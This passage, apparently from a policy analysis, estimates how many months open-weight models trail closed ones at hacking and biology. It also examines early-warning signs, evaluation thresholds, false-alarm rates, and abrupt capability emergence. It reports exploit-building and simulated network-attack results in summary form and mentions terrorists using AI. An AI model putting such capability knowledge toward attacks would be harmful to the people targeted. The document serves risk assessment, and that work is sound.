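| AISI | Hacking, open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
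| AISI | Simulated network, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| NIST, reported by The Straits Times | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

NIST's and Barry's estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by only two or three months, but the difference is important. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. If both estimates count back from August, NIST's puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of April, after those jumps, while Barry's puts it level with those of January or February, before them.

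Anthropic's results support the shorter lag, at least for building exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, and Mythos Preview in 56. The gap was wider for longer attacks. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

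### Why the figures disagree

The measured lag can be longer or shorter depending on the tasks chosen. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 on two public tests. On CyberGym, which asks models to find known flaws, it scored 84.5% and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was no lag on that test. On ExploitBench, the test with the browser flaws, it scored below both. A single lag figure for "cyber" is therefore an average over skills that spread at different speeds.

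Tests that have become too easy make the lag look shorter than it is. On the three mathematics contests in CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, all five models scored at least 95%. The questions no longer separated strong models from one another, so anyone who relied on these contests would wrongly conclude that open models had caught up completely.

Training aimed at public tests also shortens the measured lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2 only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on a well-known public set of programming problems. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, and that no developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch also says open models tend to do worse on private tests, and gives this as a reason its own estimate may be too low.

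Memorisation can have the same effect even when no one intends to cheat. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws in publicly available code. Irregular found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. Those runs may be weak evidence of how the model would do on code it has never seen. Closed models may have memorised some of the same code, so memorisation would distort the estimated lag only if it helped open and closed models by different amounts.

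Token limits matter because a model that can work for longer often gets further. Researchers sometimes describe a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of research on hacking tasks, puts GLM-5 (an open model from February 2026) 5.7 months behind the best closed models. It gives the closed GPT-5.3 Codex a horizon of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with up to 10 million tokens. The summary estimates that horizons have recently doubled every 5.7 months, so an increase that large equals about ten months of progress. Some of the increase may come from the extra attempts rather than the extra tokens, but the choice of token limit could still make a bigger difference than the 5.7-month lag.

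A tight token limit shortens the measured lag if closed models make better use of additional tokens, and lengthens it if open models do. AISI checked for this by running all 96 of its narrow tasks with up to 50 million tokens per task, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. Limiting spending instead of tokens would favour the open models, because they are cheaper to run.

Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes the lag look longer. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, for instance with better tools or instructions. AISI did not tailor its set-up to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker who has the weights could adapt the model further, though that takes skill and money. Faulty or overly compressed copies can also make an open model look worse than it is. CAISI guarded against this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and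 checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

The choice of dates can also make the lag look shorter than it is. Counting from a closed model's public release understates the time since the capability first appeared, because the developer has the model before then and, as Epoch notes, leading companies don't always release their most capable models. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it planned to publish the weights, so counting to the announcement would make the lag two weeks too short.

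For defenders who first hear of a capability when the closed model comes out, the right lag to use is the time between the public releases of the closed and open models. Counting the months the developer had the capability before release gives the true, longer lag, but it also makes these defenders' warning time negative by the same amount, so they gain no extra time to prepare.

The errors that make the lag look too short seem larger than those that make it look too long, at least for general ability, where six months is probably a better estimate than three or four. For hacking, AISI and CAISI agree on GLM-5.2 but the figures for GLM-5.3 differ, and the evidence doesn't justify an estimate more precise than four to seven months.

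### Whether the lag is stable

The lag has varied a good deal. *WeirdML* is a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of its results, finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first to do so was Meta's Llama-3-405B. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, starting with o1-preview. The first really capable open model of that kind, DeepSeek-R1, followed only four months later, though it did not catch up fully.

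Measurements conflict on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to conclude that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Epoch's average lag for general ability, however, rose from three months to four. Since the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months, a single well-timed release could explain the rise.

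AISI also warned that its July result could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3 produced no full exploits in July, but GLM-5.3 did in August. The lag for a specific ability can therefore appear to be growing without limit and then end with one release.

### Whether it holds for biology

Published estimates of how far open models lag are less carefully measured for biology than for hacking. AISI says its cyber results do not support conclusions about other abilities. CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The most direct recent evidence is SaferAI's imprecise finding that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind on biology tasks.

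In an older comparison, a version of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues had modified to be more dangerous roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months before gpt-oss, which suggests a lag of about four months. But o3 stayed ahead on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, so that figure is closer to a minimum than to an average.

AISI reports that closed models first outperformed biologists with doctorates on its open-ended questions in 2024, and first wrote feasible laboratory procedures late that year. If the lag in biology is similar to the lag in other fields, open models reached those levels during 2025.

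### What could change it

A shortage of chips should lengthen the lag, but so far open developers have managed with surprisingly little computing. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is about 11 times as high, at 6.6 × 10²⁵. Yet K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower on Epoch's index.

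By the catch-up formula given earlier, a developer with an eleventh of the computing should need more than two years to catch up if better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year. The difference could arise because Epoch's figure for GPT-5 is too high, because K2.5 is better at tests than at real work, or because Moonshot saved computing through distillation or its own methods. Developers may also be getting restricted chips despite the limits. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to American export controls. Stricter controls have not visibly lengthened the lag so far, but they could if open developers have already used up the easy savings.

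Open models could catch up faster through improvements that need no new base model. According to eWeek, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-weight base as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the gains to further training by trial and error and in artificial practice environments. This took about two months. Axios reports that Chinese developers are now tuning their open models specifically for cyber tasks.

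American companies are delaying some releases for safety reasons. If they also stop developing stronger models, followers will catch up sooner. If they keep developing them but release less, open models will trail the companies' public models by less but may fall further behind their best internal ones.

The lag would lengthen most directly if developers stopped publishing weights. Some already keep their best models closed. Meta published its Llama models, but Epoch lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through a service, and the same is true of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Once only one or two strong developers still publish weights, one company's decision to withhold a model could add months to the lag. If Z.ai had not published GLM-5.3's weights, the most cyber-capable open model at the end of August would probably have been Kimi K3.

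## What an early warning would have to do

Open-weight models match the best closed ones at hacking after roughly four to seven months. Defenders who need longer than that to prepare depend on advance warning, and the fourth premise of the argument is that no reliable sign will provide it.

An early-warning indicator is an observable sign that reliably precedes a danger by long enough to act on. A good one passes four tests:

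1. It comes early enough. By the timing condition, it has to precede the capability by at least the response time minus the lag. If defenders need 12 months and the lag is 6, the sign has to appear 6 months before any model has the capability.
2. It seldom misses a real danger.
3. It seldom gives a false alarm.
4. Someone is bound to act on it, because a particular person or organisation has a duty to do a particular thing when it appears.

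The second and third tests conflict. Flagging every model would catch all the dangerous ones but also raise a false alarm for every safe one. The fourth depends more on institutions than on the sign. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US military academy at West Point, recalls that the CIA warned senior officials in the spring and summer of 2001 that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack, possibly in the United States. The warnings were correct and came months ahead, but the attacks of 11 September still surprised those officials, who were preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq and did not take a terrorist group seriously enough.

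### Three things to be warned of

A warning about a dangerous capability can mean that it is about to appear, that it has spread, or that someone is using it. The table gives a plausible sign of each and shows how that sign does on the four tests.

| | About to appear | Has spread | In use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate sign | A developer's newest model scores just below the dangerous level | Outside testers find an open-weight model at the dangerous level | Investigators trace an attack, or preparations for one, to a model |
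| Early enough? | Possibly, by some months | Only for very quick defences | Only for later attacks |
| Seldom misses? | No, if nobody tests for the right skill | No, since stolen and private copies stay hidden | No, since users hide what they do |
| Few false alarms? | No, since the margin is deliberately cautious | Mostly, though some models do better on tests than in real work | Yes for attacks, no for suspicious questions |
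| Someone bound to act? | The developer, under its own rules | Nobody who can reverse the spread | Police and the owners of damaged systems |

Defenders can get advance warning of a capability only from a sign that it is about to appear, and only if they hear of that sign in time. If a developer sees the sign in March but tells no one until it announces the finished model in September, everyone else misses the six months of warning that the developer had.

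Signs that a capability is spreading appear when the lag is over or nearly over. The two weeks between Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 and the planned release of its weights were long enough to install urgent software fixes, but not to find and repair flaws that nobody had looked for yet.

Evidence of dangerous AI use can emerge years after the use begins. In the summer of 2025 and early 2026, Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They told her that the group had used leading AI systems since 2023, for purposes that included making bombs deadlier and studying failed attacks. Some of the group's questions would have looked harmless individually, such as one about jumping motorcycles, which the fighters wanted to do to cross defensive trenches. A filter strict enough to flag that question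 would also flag many harmless questions from other motorcyclists.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 5% are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not dangerous | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

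Of the 140 flagged models, 45 are dangerous, so a flagged model is dangerous only about 32% of the time. In general, if *b* is the share of models that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags, then

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{cb}{cb + f(1-b)}.$$

The test is still informative, since a flag raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to 32% and a pass lowers it to 0.6%. But about two in three flags are false alarms, because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones.

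If 1% of models were dangerous, 8% of the models the same test flags would be dangerous, compared with 69% if 20% of all models were dangerous. An alarm is therefore least likely to be correct while dangerous models are still rare, which is when a warning would be most useful.

A second test would help. If its errors were independent of the first test's, 81% of the models that failed both would be dangerous. However, requiring a model to fail both tests would catch only 81% of the dangerous models, and in practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. Two written biology exams, for instance, would both fail to measure whether a user could do the laboratory work.

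Whether a 32% chance of danger justifies delaying a model depends on how the potential harm compares with the cost of the delay. Suppose a delay costs *C* and would certainly prevent a harm of *H* if the model is dangerous. The delay is worthwhile if 0.32 × *H* is greater than *C*, which means the harm must be more than about 3 times the cost. A catastrophe easily meets that condition. But a company pays the whole cost of delaying its own model, while most of the harm would fall on other people. If the company expected to bear 1% of the harm, the delay would be worthwhile for the company only if the total harm were more than about 310 times the cost.

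False alarms also reduce trust in the test. Even when the test works as designed, the chance that the first three flagged models are all harmless is 0.68 cubed, or about 31%. After three expensive, unnecessary delays, a manager may well ignore the fourth alarm. It can also be hard to tell a false alarm from a successful precaution, because no harm occurs in either case.

Acting on a false alarm can be disastrous. As Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recounts, the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 on the false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. So it makes sense to respond to a warning with modest steps first, such as more testing or restricted access, and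 to keep drastic measures for stronger evidence.

### The fire alarm debate

Fire alarms do badly on the third test but still get people out of buildings. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that he can't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was a fire. He considers smoke from under a door much better evidence of fire, yet people hesitate when they see smoke and walk out calmly when they hear an alarm.

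His explanation starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke slowly entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each student in a group had reacted independently with a probability of 75%, at least one would have reacted in 98% of groups.

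Yudkowsky infers that people who suspect a fire don't want to look frightened, so each tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm faces. An alarm creates common knowledge that there may be a fire, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. People can then leave without looking foolish.

He argues that nothing will do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Even experts can think an important invention is decades away when it is only a few years off. There will be signs, but each will be open to dispute, as smoke is, and people who worry in public will still risk embarrassment. Postponing work on safety until a clear signal comes would therefore be a mistake.

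Yudkowsky borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers knew that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately. Anyone who proposed waiting should have a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to start. Without one, they are probably procrastinating.

Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI at AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*. She accepts that group pressure can stop people from reacting to danger, but thinks a single alarm matters less than he supposes. An alarm can, for example, give cautious people an excuse to leave without admitting fear, or lend authority to a course of action. Most of these effects can build up gradually. Many people have already said publicly that AGI is dangerous, and surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at around 5% make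 the worry more respectable.

Grace argues that people came to take climate change, the ozone hole, genetic engineering, COVID-19 and nuclear weapons seriously without any single moment that made concern acceptable. She also suggests building alarms on purpose instead of waiting for one.

Her examples are good evidence that a society can come to care about a danger without a fire alarm, but weaker evidence that it can do so in time. Concern about climate change has grown over decades, whereas a capability that spreads in six months leaves little time for public opinion to shift. Opinion on COVID-19 did shift within weeks, but the virus was already spreading by then.

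### From general AI to particular capabilities

Much of the difficulty in Yudkowsky's case is that people don't agree on what AGI is, so nobody can say which test result would prove that it is near. A particular dangerous capability is easier to define. The British and American AI institutes can give a model 41 browser flaws and count the working exploits it produces, and experts who disagree about AGI can still agree on the count. Someone can also decide in advance which count should trigger which response.

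A developer that delays a model over a disputed result faces almost the same social problem as the first student to leave a smoky room, because it risks looking timid while its competitors carry on. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments and companies could likewise rehearse their response to a test result, so that acting no longer depends on anyone's courage.

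In cybersecurity, small incidents are likely to come before large ones and may themselves serve as warnings. But defenders against a pathogen may get no such warning, because the first successful attack could be the catastrophe.

### Evaluations as alarms

Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something seriously harmful, are the closest thing to a purpose-built early warning. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue for such tests and distinguish whether a model is able to cause extreme harm from whether it would tend to use that ability. They recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable of extreme harm when directed by a malicious user or when pursuing harmful aims of its own.

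Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers test smaller models before a large training run, and test the large model while it trains, so that a warning could come before a dangerous capability has fully developed. The results would help developers decide whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, what to tell outsiders, and how strongly to protect the weights. The researchers caution against trusting the tests too much, since a model may have dangerous abilities that the tests fail to reveal.

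Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a serious risk without further safeguards. To leave a safety margin, the company also uses alert thresholds, which are lower scores chosen so that a model should pass them before it reaches a critical level. In the first version (May 2024), the company aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning.

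The size of the margin depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 80, scores rise by 4 points a month, and the company tests every 3 months. A model could gain 12 points between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 68. If safeguards take another 2 months to prepare, the threshold should be no higher than 60. A sudden jump of 25 points would still exceed the margin, and lowering the threshold to allow for such jumps would cause more false alarms.

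One such alert came in 2025, when Google reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks but had not reached the critical level. Google thought a later version might reach that level within months and sped up work on its safeguards. The alert gave Google time to prepare its own model for release, which is a much smaller job than preparing everyone else for a version without safeguards.

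OpenAI tried to build an early warning for biology in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse harmful questions. All participants answered questions about making a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and experts scored the answers out of 10.

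| Average gain from GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Biologists | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement. The study was too small to establish much more, with only about 25 people in each of its four groups. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a plausible assumption, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 1.1 points to reach the usual threshold for significance. OpenAI would have needed about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points.

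OpenAI called the method a possible "tripwire" that would show the need for caution and further testing. It also admitted that nobody had established how large a gain would count as a meaningful increase in risk. Without an agreed figure, people could disagree about whether a gain of 2 points was a warning.

### An alarm that went off

Adler wrote in May 2025 that the early-warning system "has now been triggered", after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help ordinary people make biological weapons. He expected other developers to reach the same level within months.

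"Could not rule out" is a sensitive trigger because it requires action before anyone has shown that the danger is real. Anthropic responded by tightening security around the weights, training the model to refuse questions about biological weapons and adding defences against jailbreaks. The alarm therefore passed the fourth test inside the company, though Adler notes that Anthropic appeared to have loosened its own security requirements just in time to meet them.

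Nobody outside Anthropic had a comparable duty. Adler pointed out that no American law required developers to test for such abilities, and that the House of Representatives had just passed a bill that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July 2025. OpenAI applied its biology safeguards to ChatGPT Agent the same month, and in September California passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These steps had several causes, so it is hard to say how much the alarm contributed.

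A year later, the American government took stronger action in response to newer models, issuing an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asked forecasters when a government would restrict a model's release, did not count this directive because the models were already out. Some of its forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached the dangerous threshold. Others argued that voluntary restraint takes the place of state action, so the decision made them expect government restrictions later.

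It is still unclear whether the May 2025 alarm was true or false. If open models followed with the usual delay, they matched Opus 4 between September and December 2025. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of the Belfer Center's study of AI-enabled terrorism, said in October 2026 that there had been no major biological or chemical incident (Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026)). That could be because the models gave little practical help, as the laboratory trial with novices suggests, or because hardly anyone capable of an attack has tried. Until someone can tell these explanations apart, nobody can calculate how often this kind of alarm is wrong.

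### The evidence dilemma

Governments face this uncertainty whenever they consider a new rule. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the evidence dilemma. AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Measures taken early may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, a model fails the first test on the day the capability appears, which puts the chance that it is dangerous at 32%. A second failure would raise this to 81%, but the second test takes three months. If the lag is six months, waiting for the second result uses up half of it. A cautious government would start the cheap or slow preparations after the first result and decide on the expensive ones after the second.

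The report's 2025 edition described two approaches that might ease the dilemma. One is to agree in advance on measures that new evidence of risk will trigger. The other is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. They differ most when test results are inconclusive, because the developer can then release the model under the first approach but has to wait under the second. For an open-weight model, the second approach is safer because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken delay, can't be reversed, but it would hold back many harmless models.

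### Predictions stated in advance

Another way to prepare for disputed evidence is to write down beforehand what you expect to see. The Belfer Center did this in October 2026 with a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out what led to it. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may happen.

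Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the study counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. This definition will make it harder to dispute afterwards whether a major attack has occurred. But only an attack can confirm a prediction about how one will happen, and by then it is too late for a warning. Casper hopes the study will help prevent the first major attack, or at least speed up an informed discussion that prevents a second.

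In the same interview he said that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. Such an attack using a well-protected closed model would count against this. Governments could use the claim to decide which models to watch, but it covers too many models to help them decide when to act.

He also said that open models reliably stay about six months behind, so one might match the hacking ability of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol "by around Christmas". People can check this forecast without waiting for an attack. To serve as an early warning, it would need a named test, a score that counts as a match, and someone with a duty to respond when an open model reaches that score.

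## Why new dangerous capabilities are hard to foresee

Casper's forecast that an open model might match Mythos around Christmas is about an ability that some closed models already have. Abilities that no model has yet are harder to foresee. Some abilities appear abruptly, models can improve after their developers have tested them, trends speed up or slow down, and tests that become too easy no longer measure the best models. These obstacles make specific predictions unreliable, but they don't rule out forecasts of general progress.

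### Sudden appearance

A language model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers train it with more computing power. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that many individual abilities do not follow such a curve. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

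"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes the example of simple arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then scored well above chance at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA made the same jump only at 68 billion.

Another example is a test of whether a model understands a word's meaning in context. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design might be at fault. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, which had the same general design but was trained with about eight times as much computation, so even GPT-3's developers had misjudged what progress on the test would require.

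In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets four digits right, strict marking gives it zero. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. The probability that it gets all *L* tokens right is

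$$P = p^L.$$

As *p* rises steadily, *P* stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the wrong tokens, and the jump became a steady improvement. When they added more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under strict scoring, so the original tests had been too small to detect their ability. They also looked at the emergent abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

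Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their reply does not rule out real jumps. Wei and colleagues had already conceded that strict marking can hide gradual progress, but doubted that this was the whole explanation. Later evidence partly supports that doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of exam questions with measures that give credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Performance still rose sharply only once the model's training error had fallen below a certain level. Strict marking therefore explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all of them.

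### A task with 32 steps

Strict marking can be the right choice for a dangerous capability, because an attacker who needs every step to work gains little from completing most of them. Attacking the simulated company network that AISI calls "The Last Ones" takes 32 steps. Suppose that all 32 are equally hard, that success at each step is independent of the others, and that any failure ends the attempt. The formula then gives these results.

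| Success at each step | Success at the whole task | Average steps completed | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 | 99% |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 71% |
| 97% | 38% | 20.1 | 1% |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 | Almost 0% |

The table supports both sides of the debate. When the model's success rate at each step rises from 90% to 99%, it improves by only a tenth, and a tester who records the average number of steps completed can see the model getting closer to success. But the model completes the whole attack 21 times as often, and that increase is real whichever measure the tester uses. A tester who counts only completed attacks would probably see none in ten attempts at the 90% level and might conclude that the model was harmless.

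Real results show a similar pattern. In the joint British and American tests on this network, the leading American models got about two thirds further than Kimi K3 on average, but the two strongest of them completed the whole attack at least six times as often as Kimi K3 did.

Counting the steps in an attack makes forecasting easier only if the forecaster knows which steps a real attack needs and how fast models are improving at them. Small errors in estimating reliability at each step can produce large errors in the forecast. For a 32-step attack, a forecaster who expects the next model to be 97% reliable at each step will predict a 38% success rate, but if the model reaches 99%, the actual rate will be 72%.

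Real attacks also break the formula's assumptions. A model that detects its mistakes and tries again can finish more often than the formula predicts, which makes the rise less steep. But one especially hard step can stop a model, as may have happened when GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11. Progress then looks flat until a new model gets past that step and completes several more at once.

### Predicting an ability during training

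Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten models of each size that started from different random weights.

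One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. Models of the same size learned this at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. The ability appeared abruptly, when a model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to.

Baherwani and colleagues then copied these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump. This gave the earlier version most of the ability, so it already had nearly everything else the task required while it was still failing the test. These tasks are far simpler than hacking or biology, but they show that one training run may not reveal when an ability will appear in another, even if the two models have the same design.

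Researchers may be able to make more precise predictions by looking inside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) tried to predict the emergence of induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has occurred before and continue it as it went the first time. The experiment used 30 very small models, all trained in the same way on an artificial language but from different random starting weights. Earlier research had found that a simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, forms before induction, so Howe used its formation as the warning.

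The warning appeared in the 30 models in almost the same order as the ability did (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). It typically came 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training run. Howe used half of the models to set a prediction window 300 steps wide, and the other 15 all acquired the ability within that window. The same rule, fixed in advance, then worked for 10 out of 10 models of a different width and 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language.

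Tracking the training error ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, when the jump had almost begun. A prediction can therefore be very accurate but too late to be useful.

Howe also tried to make the method fail by training models on a new artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction. The component therefore formed even in models that could not learn induction, and the simple rule gave a false alarm for all ten of them. A stricter rule that also required early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour gave no false alarms. The 975-step lead did not hold in general either, since it more than doubled when Howe halved the size of the adjustments made in training.

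This is encouraging evidence that some sudden abilities have detectable precursors, but the method requires researchers to know in advance which component forms first. Finding software flaws or planning laboratory work probably depends on many components, and nobody appears to have identified a comparable signal for either. Even if the same 15% lead applied to a frontier model that trained for three months, the warning would come about two weeks ahead, and only the developer could see it.

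### Improvement after release

A model's abilities can also grow after training ends. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that do this, such as giving a model a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, or writing a program that lets it plan and check its own work. To compare them, they asked how much more training computing would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with computing *C* performs, with the technique, as well as a model trained with *C′* would without it, then

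$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. The table shows four of the techniques, with the cost of any extra training as a share of the original training cost.

| Technique | Result | Gain | Extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | A model with 6.7 billion weights beat GPT-3, with 175 billion, on some tests of facts and arithmetic | Over 20 | About 0.1% |
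| Running a model inside a program that explores and tests several solutions | GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, prompted in the ordinary way, on a coding test | Over 10 | None |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | A model with 6 billion weights beat one with 175 billion on word problems in mathematics | Over 26 | About 0.05% |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | The small model roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests | About 10 | About 2.5% |

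These improvements are cheap enough for many people to make. The computing used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. Extra training at 1% of that cost would be $500,000. One of the techniques needed only 0.01%, which would be $5,000. Some techniques make a model much more expensive to run, though. The program that made GPT-3.5 outperform GPT-4 used about 80 times as much computing per problem. That expense matters less to an attacker who needs one success than to a company with millions of customers.

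A fivefold gain is large compared with the lag. If the cost of training a model to a given standard falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, as in the earlier example, a fivefold drop takes about 13 months. In the best case, a new technique could give an existing model the equivalent of a year's progress on a particular task within weeks.

Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains are also limited to certain tasks, whereas more training tends to improve a model generally. But a narrow gain can still be dangerous, since an improvement in hacking alone would be enough for an attacker.

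Meta's Llama-3-405B shows how a new training method can add capabilities to a model that is already public. Meta published the model's weights in July 2024, two months before OpenAI introduced its first models that reason at length. By February 2025, other researchers had published a set of about 1,000 worked examples of such reasoning. The set was so small that anyone with the necessary hardware could train an ordinary model on it very cheaply, and people who had a copy of Llama could use it to turn Llama into a reasoning model. No test in July 2024 could have measured the resulting capabilities, because the training method did not exist yet.

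A test at release shows only the minimum a model can do, because someone else may later get more out of it with different tools, instructions or computing power. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside programs for running a model raised the average success rate on a set of software tasks by almost 40% compared with a simple set-up. The advantage has since shrunk, but AISI can't tell whether such programs have become less important, the test has become too easy, or developers have not caught up with the newest models.

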